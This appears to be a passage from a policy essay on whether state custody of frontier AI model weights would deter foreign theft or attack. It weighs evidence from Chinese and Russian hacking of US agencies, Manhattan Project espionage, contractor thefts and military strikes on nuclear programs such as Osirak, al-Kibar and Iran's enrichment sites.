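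In February 2026 the administration paused several other restrictions on Chinese technology before Trump's planned trip to Beijing, including limits on Chinese hardware in American data centers, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). Congress has concentrated on defense. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed voluntary security standards for telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Warner called the Salt Typhoon breach the worst telecommunications hack in American history.

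Salt Typhoon weakens the case that state custody would trigger retaliation for a theft. Chinese hackers collected the president-elect's communications, and his administration still reportedly decided that a trade deal mattered more than retaliating. The theft of 22 million personnel and clearance files didn't compel Obama to retaliate either. Both intrusions were public knowledge, and in both cases Congress and the press asked what the government would do.

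Trump might have reacted differently if the hackers had entered a weapons laboratory instead of phone networks owned by companies. But he would have had the same trade deal to protect, and China could have threatened the same economic retaliation.

### The cases of 2026

In August 2026 the Justice Department disclosed another long campaign against the government. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* describes a company in Nanjing that ran two hacking platforms, mainly for the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. One platform scanned the internet for devices such as home routers and infected them. The other hid the origin of attacks by sending them through those devices. Since 2018, hackers had used the tools against the Federal Reserve, NASA, the Department of Energy and the Justice Department itself, and in 2026 they attacked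 the Senate.

The announced response was to seize three internet domains, which stopped both platforms from working because they depended on those domains. The Attorney General's statements were tougher than the action and included a promise in MeriTalk that state-sponsored hackers "will be stopped and prosecuted". In Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* (2026), Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the campaign "classic espionage", but also worried about stolen intellectual property, since the alleged targets included national laboratories and defense contractors. Model weights at Los Alamos would raise the same difficulty, because they are both a government secret and a company's product.

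In June, the Justice Department (2026) used the same tool against a different kind of spying when it seized 13 websites that suspected Chinese agents had used to approach Americans with security clearances.

In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions over the theft of company secrets. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his firm Operation Zero, and one other company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero buys and sells ways of breaking into software. It had obtained hacking tools from an insider at the American defense contractor that had built them for the United States and its allies.

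Of all these cases, the stolen hacking tools most resemble a frontier model's weights. They were digital files with obvious uses for spies, a private company held them, and the owner still had them after the theft. The United States punished the buyer, but the buyer was a broker in Russia, with which it had no trade truce to protect. It's hard to know whether it would have punished a Chinese agency the same way.

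The October sanctions on five Chinese entities over Linwei Ding's theft from Google are better evidence on that point. Washington imposed them on Chinese businesses less than a year after it reportedly spared the Ministry of State Security. The State Department's wording followed the same law, which punishes anyone who knowingly takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". But a startup and its investors are much smaller targets than a spy agency, and Chinese leaders may have had less reason to risk the truce over them.

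### Whether custody would change the category

The 2026 cases fit the old distinction fairly well. The United States seized domains in response to spying on agencies and imposed sanctions in response to theft from companies. State custody of model weights could therefore deprive it of its best grounds for complaint. If China copied a model from Los Alamos, its diplomats could quote Clapper and Hayden and say that China had taken a state secret from a nuclear weapons laboratory, as the United States would have done to China.

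But whether a theft breaks the 2015 agreement depends on the thief's purpose, so putting model weights in state custody wouldn't by itself change whether stealing them breaks it. If Chinese intelligence copied a model from an American company and used it only to help its own hackers, the theft wouldn't clearly break the agreement, because no Chinese company would gain a competitive advantage. If the same agency copied the model from Los Alamos and passed it to DeepSeek, the theft would break the agreement, even though the victim was a government laboratory.

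American law also lets the government treat theft from its own computers as commercial theft. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos remains OpenAI's product, so stealing it would probably still be theft of an American company's trade secret. The government could impose the same kind of sanctions it did over Google's secrets.

A spy's purpose is hard to prove, though, and state custody would make it harder. Investigators could guess why a Chinese officer wanted Westinghouse's pipe designs while the company was negotiating with a Chinese power company. It would be much harder to guess why a spy wanted a model from a classified network, because intelligence agencies and weapons scientists also use it there. China could keep the model within its intelligence services for a year before giving it to companies. Custody would therefore probably weaken the charge of commercial theft but not rule it out.

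The same problem already affects the companies' own copies. Once the NSA is using a model to look for weaknesses in China's infrastructure, Chinese spies have an ordinary intelligence reason to steal that model from its maker. State access alone blurs the line between a trade secret and a state secret, so a government that wanted to keep the distinction clear would have to avoid both holding the weights and using the model for such work.

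### SolarWinds

Washington's response to the SolarWinds hack is the best counterexample to the idea that it tolerates spying on governments. Russian intelligence got into nine federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration said the operation was likely Russian. On 15 April the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in its *Fact Sheet* (2021). It also announced sanctions on six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, new limits on lending to the Russian state, and the expulsion of ten Russian officials from Washington.

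In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the SolarWinds breach deserved such a response when the United States and its allies also spy. An official answered that the breach was extremely broad, that it could have turned from spying into disruption faster than defenders could react, and that it put an undue burden on the victims, who were mostly private and had to pay for the cleanup.

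Those reasons apply less well to weights in state custody. A careful thief who copied one model from one government server would not be hacking on a vast scale or imposing costs on thousands of private companies. The danger of disruption might still apply, since an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it. But officials did not indicate that they objected to the theft of government secrets in itself. They punished Russia for being reckless, and a thief could steal more selectively to avoid that charge.

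The punishment was also mild. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the sanctions "relatively limited". The most important new measure barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued ruble bonds directly from the Russian state, but left them free to trade existing ones. Officials valued the market for these bonds at about $185 billion, with foreigners owning roughly a quarter. They expected the ban to raise Russia's borrowing costs, as fears of such a measure had done before. They delayed it for two months to avoid upsetting the markets, repeatedly called their response proportionate, and mentioned that Biden had just offered Putin a summit.

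That package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, and officials wouldn't say that the ten expelled Russians had worked on SolarWinds. But they did say that part of the response would remain unseen. The United States may have retaliated in secret after this or any of the other intrusions. If it did, Russian and Chinese leaders know more about American resolve than the public does.

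### Would the weights be different?

Model weights are worth more than personnel files, so a president who showed restraint over the theft of 22 million records might still react strongly to the theft of a model. This seems plausible if the model gave China a real military advantage, particularly if it was well ahead of anything China had. Washington has never had to respond publicly to a confirmed theft of that kind, so its past restraint over less valuable secrets isn't conclusive evidence of how it would respond.

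But a more valuable secret is also more tempting to steal. Hayden defended the theft of the personnel records because they were so useful to an intelligence service. By that reasoning, a powerful model is an even more legitimate target. The most valuable weights will still be the most worth stealing unless the extra punishment China expects grows faster than the value of the model.

The record is also biased because it omits operations that were successfully deterred. China may have considered dozens of operations against American nuclear laboratories and dropped them for fear of punishment. The agency breaches in the table appear to have involved unclassified systems, so they reveal little about how Washington would respond to a theft from a classified network. Governments may hide thefts from classified networks, and they protect those networks much better, so even if there had been no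 break-ins, that wouldn't prove that fear of punishment was the reason. The record does show that government ownership alone hasn't kept foreign spies out. They have entered the personnel office, the Treasury, the State Department, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, and some of them came back after earlier hackers had faced sanctions.

These cases bear most on L, the loss that retaliation would inflict in the formula for when theft is worthwhile. In the earlier example L was 50, and custody raised the expected cost of theft from 13 to 29 by tripling the chance of retaliation. But freezing the American assets of a hacker in Shanghai, who may not have any, does little harm to the Chinese state. If L is 5 instead of 50, the same tripling raises the expected cost only from 5.8 to 7.4, against an expected gain of 50. Custody could make retaliation certain and still do little to deter theft, unless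 the United States was also willing to impose much harsher penalties than it has so far.

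## Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and on private contractors

During the Second World War, Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built it. Nothing known to have been taken in the recent break-ins at American agencies was as valuable. The theft is a problem for the argument that a Manhattan Project for AI would keep the technology safe because the government would guard it. Other Soviet spies were stealing from private manufacturers in the same years, so we can ask whether state control attracted the spies or whether they went after useful weapons regardless of who held them.

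### How Moscow learned of the bomb

The first leak came from Britain. In July 1941 a committee of physicists reported to the British government that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, which would take two or three years to make. John Cairncross probably passed the report to Moscow. He was secretary to the minister who oversaw the British atomic program and had been a Soviet spy since the mid-1930s, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project. Moscow had the report by October but did nothing with it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, attributes this to the German advance on Moscow and to the suspicion of Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, that the British material was a trap.

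The next clue was that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, noticed this and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably made little difference.

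American physicists had begun withholding these papers voluntarily in 1940, and the Army took over the bomb project only in the summer of 1942. The gap Flyorov noticed was therefore a result of secrecy, which a private lab can also impose, rather than state custody. Much of the research was still unpublished in 1946, when the Army was preparing to relax its rules (APS News, 2024). The gap was informative because Soviet scientists didn't know whether anyone was seriously trying to build a bomb. The Chinese government already knows that American labs are building powerful AI, so a similar gap wouldn't reveal it.

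Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb soon, until secret reports of massive British and American programs changed their minds, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, partly because of intelligence about German work. The project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, later pleaded with Beria for more support in a letter, published by the Wilson Center, that cited the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad.

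But the Soviet project stayed small. In May 1945, Holloway says, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people. Soviet leaders had known for years about the enormous secret American project, but they didn't try to match it until it had produced a working bomb. Spying cost much less than building a bomb, so they were willing to do it on weaker evidence that a bomb would work.

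The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that official enthusiasm can alarm a rival. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one, but Beria did not act on the proposal. President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb program at the end of January 1950, when neither country had a workable design. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within a month. Beria had been busy with the first atomic test until August 1949, so he might have returned to the subject anyway. Still, a president announcing a national AI project would be doing something similar to what Truman did, while a laboratory quietly installing a copy of a finished model would not.

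### The spies inside

At least five people inside the American project passed information to Moscow, and a sixth did so from the allied project in Canada.

| Spy | Access | Exposure | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Klaus Fuchs**, German-born British physicist | Uranium enrichment, then bomb design at Los Alamos | Confession and arrest in early 1950 | 14-year sentence in Britain; served nine |
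| **Theodore Hall**, American physicist | Bomb design at Los Alamos | FBI questioning in 1951; public exposure in the 1990s | None |
| **David Greenglass**, American soldier and machinist | Molds for the bomb's explosive parts at Los Alamos | Arrest in June 1950 | 15-year sentence |
| **George Koval**, American soldier trained by Soviet military intelligence | Radiation safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at a plant in Ohio that made polonium for the bomb's trigger | Left for the Soviet Union in 1948; public exposure in 2007 | None |
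| **Oscar Seborer**, American soldier and technician | Technical work at Los Alamos | Public exposure in 2019 | None |
| **Allan Nunn May**, British physicist | Reactor research in Canada and Chicago | Arrest in early 1946 | Ten-year sentence in Britain |

Fuchs did the most damage. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he was one of three British scientists with access to all of Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. He was at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. According to *Spies*, an account by the laboratory, he worked there on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and gave sketches of the bomb to his courier, Harry Gold.

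His reports also explained why the Americans needed implosion. Plutonium atoms split on their own so often that a simpler bomb would fizzle. Soviet scientists could not find this out themselves because they had no plutonium.

Hall was still a teenager when he offered Moscow what he knew about the same bomb. Greenglass was a machinist with no scientific training, but he could supply mechanical details that a theorist like Fuchs might have missed. Because these sources didn't work together, Moscow could also check each one's information against the others'.

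The United States caught Fuchs mainly through Venona, an Army codebreaking program that began in 1943 and eventually decrypted nearly 3,000 Soviet intelligence messages, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Fuchs confessed to the British in January 1950. That May he identified Gold from photographs. Gold's confession led the FBI to Greenglass, and Greenglass led it to his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, according to the museum.

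Venona also pointed to Hall, but he admitted nothing, and the government didn't want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so it never charged him. A government might keep quiet about stolen weights for the same reason.

Koval and Seborer were even more successful at avoiding exposure. Vladimir Putin made Koval's spying public when he awarded him a posthumous medal, nearly six decades after Koval had returned to the Soviet Union. Seborer's role stayed hidden for 70 years, until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced it together from a few dozen pages in a huge release of FBI files.

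### Why the guards missed them

The Army's own secret report of December 1945 concluded that it had guarded the project "more drastically" than any other highly secret wartime development (Batvinis, 2014, *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*). Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. These figures come from a history that the Department of Energy later declassified, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

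Most of the leaks were harmless. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve* describes a contractor who left a classified file at a train station, and says the Army caught 1,500 minor offenders while the major ones got away. Fuchs was already spying in 1944, when officials wrote in part of the project's internal history that they believed they had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014) found this statement on a page that censors had withheld by mistake.

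Fences and armed guards couldn't stop spies who had permission to be inside. The British government vouched for Fuchs, and the Americans accepted its word without making further inquiries. The project divided its work into compartments so that most people knew only what they needed for their own jobs, but some had to understand how the parts of the bomb fit together, and Fuchs was one of them. Los Alamos gathered these people in one place and let its scientists talk fairly freely because the work went faster that way. Even Greenglass learned much more than his duties required.

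Model weights may be easier to protect from insiders than the bomb's design was. Fuchs couldn't have worked on the bomb without learning its design, and he carried that knowledge out in his head. A scientist can use a model every day without being able to copy the file that contains it, and nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. Knowledge of how to train a model is much more like what Fuchs knew, and a national project would probably concentrate it as Los Alamos did.

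The government may also have become better at protecting its secrets. The Joint Committee knew of no successful theft of atomic secrets from the United States after mid-1946, when Congress created a civilian commission to run the program. Fuchs kept spying, but in Britain. This record supports the claim that state control can eventually protect secrets, although the committee had an interest in believing so and didn't yet know about Hall, Koval or Seborer.

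### How much time the theft saved

The Joint Committee's staff estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. They counted the contributions of four men, including Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950 and may not have spied before that. Some other estimates are about two years (Federation of American Scientists). Holloway puts the saving at months or even years (cited in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Haynes thinks the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually, but that espionage made the work much faster and cheaper because its scientists could avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*).

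The estimated time savings are small compared with the work that remained. Kurchatov's team copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly, but they had to check the stolen description themselves in case it was wrong. They also needed plutonium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium to make any. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide that spring, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. That is perhaps half as much time as all the spying saved.

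Stolen knowledge didn't guarantee results, either. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's information about gaseous diffusion but produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. His reports on the hydrogen bomb were misleading because the early American ideas didn't work. Soviet physicists kept trying to make them practical until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

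Stolen weights, unlike a stolen bomb design, are a finished product. A thief with suitable chips and software could have the model running within days and could test it on difficult problems, whereas Beria had no such test for the British report. Stolen weights could therefore help a rival much sooner than the bomb design helped the Soviet Union, which took four years to build and detonate a bomb from Fuchs's description.

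Chips play a role similar to the one uranium played in building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union found plenty once it looked hard enough. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so controlling them may limit a thief for longer. The Soviet program also produced people who could design the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb, whereas merely running a stolen model wouldn't produce people who could design its successor.

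### Who paid for it

The punishments fell almost entirely on the spies. Gold received 30 years in prison, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. The two Soviet officials who had supervised Gold in New York had gone home long before the FBI arrested him.

The Soviet state apparently faced no specific penalty for the spying. Washington restricted trade with the Soviet bloc in those years, but it would have done so without the atomic spies. Britain arguably suffered more, because the Fuchs case helped wreck its talks with the United States about sharing nuclear technology again.

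The United States had also passed up a chance to arrest Soviet spies during the war. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet source, and watched Arthur Adams, the Soviet officer handling him. They arrested neither, partly because Washington didn't want to upset an ally that was fighting Germany, according to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Instead, the Army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him far from the project. The Trump administration reportedly made a similar judgment in 2025, when it put a trade truce ahead of sanctions on China's spy agency.

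By the time Fuchs confessed, the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. Any punishment severe enough to hurt Moscow would have risked a confrontation with a new nuclear power that the theft had helped create. Stolen weights could also make punishment riskier, on a smaller scale, if they improved a rival's ability to hack back. A threat to punish the theft would then have to be believable even after the thief had grown stronger.

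The main American response was to build a bigger weapon. Fuchs's confession came too late to affect Truman's first order on the hydrogen bomb, but his case influenced a second one soon afterwards, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Soviet Union therefore faced a faster American program after the theft, though Moscow could hardly have expected this in 1944, and expecting it might not have changed anything.

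The episode counts against the idea that thieves are afraid to steal from a state simply because it is a state. The Soviet Union spied on the most closely guarded American program while it depended on American supplies to fight the war. But this doesn't show that a state can't deter theft. The United States made no threat to deter theft of the bomb's design, and could hardly have made one about a project whose existence it denied.

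### Robbing the contractors

Julius Rosenberg is famous as an atomic spy, but his network mostly stole military technology unrelated to the atomic bomb. Usdin (2005), in *Tracking Julius Rosenberg’s Lesser Known Associates*, argues that these thefts were extremely valuable. Two members, the engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, worked at Western Electric, a private company that made radars for the armed forces. They photographed more than 9,000 pages of secret documents on over 100 weapons programs, according to a memoir by one of their Soviet handlers, who had reason to exaggerate.

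Rosenberg himself stole a proximity fuse from Emerson Radio, where he inspected equipment for the Army. The fuse uses a tiny radio to make a shell explode near its target. He gave it to his handler in late 1944. The network also provided a 12,000-page design manual for the P-80, the first American jet fighter to enter service. That manual probably came from a member who worked at a government aeronautics laboratory, so even this network did not steal only from private firms.

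The thefts probably weren't decisive during the war, because the Soviet Union was struggling to make enough basic weapons and could make little use of advanced technology. They were much more useful afterwards. In 1949 Soviet factories began mass-producing copies of an American radar whose blueprints Barr had stolen. Usdin says the fuse, a stolen aiming computer and an improved version of the radar helped the Soviet Union shoot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960.

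Engineers who planned mass production had to understand the whole weapon, so compartmentalization worked no better at Western Electric than at Los Alamos. Barr's department had access to the entire plant. The company was also worse than the Army at vetting its staff. The Army fired Barr as a communist in February 1942, and Western Electric hired him within a month. Barr claimed he had quit to look for a better job, and the company never checked with the Army. Emerson hired Rosenberg in 1945, almost immediately after the Army dismissed him too. But the government never warned the companies, and it treated both men as possible subversives rather than possible spies. The Army had tried to fire Rosenberg in 1941, but a civil service panel believed his denials.

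This is modest evidence that state custody offers protection. Both men passed the Army's vetting at first, but the Army eventually found them out, and private companies then hired them anyway.

### The bombsight and the centrifuge

German intelligence had stolen from an American contractor a few years earlier. In 1937 and 1938 Hermann Lang, a German-born inspector at the Norden company in New York, copied plans of its bombsight, a mechanical computer that calculated when a bomber's crew should release their bombs. The FBI arrested him in 1941 along with the rest of a large spy ring, and he received an 18-year sentence. Germany suffered no particular consequences. The Soviet agents Barr and Sarant later had access to the details of the same bombsight.

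A. Q. Khan's theft in the Netherlands is the most instructive contractor case because the technology was for civilian use. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor for Urenco, a consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges could also enrich uranium for bombs. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister that year. He had helped translate German centrifuge designs, and he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with what he had learned, including which companies made the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

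A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court threw out the conviction because he had never properly received the summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 for building an enrichment plant rather than for the theft. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and restored the aid.

### State status or military value?

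The military value of the technology explains these thefts better than whether a government held it. Soviet intelligence stole atomic bomb secrets from an Army project and radar secrets from a telephone company's manufacturing arm. Germany stole a bombsight design from a private factory, and Khan took technology that its owners meant for power stations. Haynes similarly notes that Soviet spies followed American industry as it turned to military production during the war. If the same holds for AI, a model that is good at hacking will attract foreign intelligence services whether a government or a company holds it.

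But the comparison is weak, because none of the victims was purely a government operation or as independent of the state as a company that sells AI to the public. The American firms were making secret weapons for the government, so their secrets were state secrets too. The Manhattan Project relied on private companies and a university. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant, Monsanto managed the Ohio plant where Koval worked, and the University of California operated Los Alamos. Urenco belonged partly to governments.

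Military value and state control also tend to go together, because governments take over the technologies they think will win wars. To separate their effects on spying, a historian would need cases of heavily guarded but useless secrets, and of powerful weapons that no government had noticed. The known cases don't include such comparisons, because almost all are successful thefts that were later uncovered. Like the record of recent break-ins, they leave out the targets that spies considered and left alone.

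The best evidence would be a comparison of how spies treated the same secret before and after a government took custody of it. The bomb nearly allows this comparison, because university scientists did much of the early work before the Army took charge in 1942. Soviet interest grew after that, but the project also went from laboratory experiments to factories within months, so it is hard to tell whether custody or the project's growth drew the added interest. The same problem would arise with a national AI project that began just as the models became much more capable.

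## Sabotage and strikes against state nuclear programs

The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by copying it. Other governments that feared a rival's bomb have tried to stop its development by sabotaging or bombing nuclear sites. People who warn that China might attack an American AI project expect it to act from the same fear. In the formula for when sabotage is worthwhile, H is the harm a rival expects to avoid by stopping a project. The nuclear cases give some idea of how large H had to seem before a government acted, and of whether it cared who owned the target.

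### How often states attack nuclear programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country with the program had a highly autocratic government, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests clashed. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers.

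Attacks on state nuclear programs are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts "more than a dozen" since 1941, and most took place during wars already under way. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq repeatedly bombed a half-built Iranian power plant at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel.

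Fuhrmann also describes about ten rivalries in which one government seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but got no encouragement. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India dropped the plan at the last minute.

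The statistics are weak evidence because they cover so few attacks. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and got the same result on violent conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps. This confirms the calculations, but Iraq and Israel still account for a large share of the attacks.

Covert operations are more common than air strikes. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts 70 known operations against nuclear programs from 1940 to 2023, including cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and limited strikes. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s, though some of that increase may reflect better reporting. Israel is the suspected attacker in many of the cases.

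### A fertilizer company's heavy water

The earliest target in the record was a privately owned plant at Vemork in Norway, which Germany occupied during the Second World War. Its owner, Norsk Hydro, used the site mainly to make hydrogen for fertilizer, but the plant was also the only source of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows down neutrons. German reactor experiments needed heavy water, and Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb.

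A British commando raid on the Vemork heavy water plant in Norway failed in 1942. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant and blew up the production equipment. The Germans repaired it, and that November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site. Fuhrmann says the bombing set production back by a few months. In 1944 the Germans gave up on the plant and tried to ship the remaining heavy water out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

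No single attack did lasting damage, but together they cut off the supply. The attacks may not have prevented a German bomb, because the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies didn't know that, and they attacked because they feared Germany would build one.

Private ownership did not protect Norsk Hydro's heavy water plant from the Allies. Germany controlled Norway and took the heavy water, so the Allies had no reason to care who owned the plant. If the National Security Agency depended on a company's data center, China might likewise consider it a target regardless of who owned it.

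### Osirak

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad is the most thoroughly studied case. The Iraqi state owned the reactor, but France had supplied it for research. According to USC Dornsife, French technicians worked at the site, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited it, and France had pledged to shut the reactor down if Iraq misused it.

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, thought Iraq would use the reactor it was buying from France to make plutonium for bombs and then drop them on Israel. Before resorting to an air strike, Israel tried other ways to stop the project, but none worked. It tried to talk France out of the sale, leaked alarming stories to the press and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, turned to sabotage and murder. In April 1979 explosions hit a warehouse on the French coast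 where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian companies that supplied laboratory equipment, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project.

Begin's colleagues were divided. His deputy and the head of military intelligence both questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, but Begin told them he would not allow another Holocaust. He wanted to strike before the reactor started up, so that the bombing wouldn't spread radioactive material. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

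Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the Israeli raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the raid caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could produce about 8 kilograms a year, while France estimated 4, Iraq 2, and the CIA 1. The Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

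Evading the inspections would also have been very hard. According to Reiter, Iraqi workers would have had to move radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. The diversion would have used more fuel than research needed, so France would probably have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the Osirak raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route to the bomb, by enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. But it also triggered a secret weapons program, whereas Iraq's earlier efforts had been directionless and disorganized. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, even though it had run the program very inefficiently. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on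 Osirak?* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures for the program's growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Scholars disagree about how serious Iraq was about building a nuclear weapon before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build one, so he might eventually have set up a secret program even if Israel had done nothing. The raid deprived Iraq of its French supplier, since France never rebuilt the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay for it. But the raid also freed Saddam from French supervision, and Iraq replaced a reactor that foreigners could watch with a secret program.

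### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed another reactor, which the Syrian government was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. As before, Israel feared that a hostile neighbor would get a nuclear weapon, and it struck before the reactor was running. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to carry out the strike. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning.

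Israel faced very little blowback for the attack, which few leaders condemned. Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have prevented rebuilding anyway. The Arms Control Association attributes the strike's success to Syria lacking the scientific expertise to start again.

Comparing these cases in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again would cost too much. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince doubters in its government that they need a bomb. This hypothesis draws on very few cases, but if it applies to AI, it gives other countries little reason to attack the United States, which has the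 most advanced AI industry in the world.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

The United States and Israel feared that Iran would use its state-owned uranium enrichment plant at Natanz to make material for bombs. They are widely believed to have created Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, though neither has admitted it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association estimates that cyberattacks on the centrifuges delayed Iran's program by only months, and Horschig argues that Stuxnet encouraged Iran to expand the program.

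Between 2007 and the Israeli campaign of June 2025, attackers also killed ten scientists who worked on Iran's nuclear program, according to Georgia Tech. The Arms Control Association saw no sign that such killings had slowed the program.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an air strike on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war against each other and Iran had spread its nuclear work over many sites, some of them possibly secret. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Nine days later the United States joined in, hitting the enrichment plant at Natanz, another built under a mountain at Fordow, and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, so the attack fits the finding that violence between two countries makes attacks on nuclear facilities more likely. But Iran's decision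 to spread out its facilities did not deter the attackers.

The strikes heavily damaged the enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment, which was leaked, estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. The delay is uncertain partly because the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

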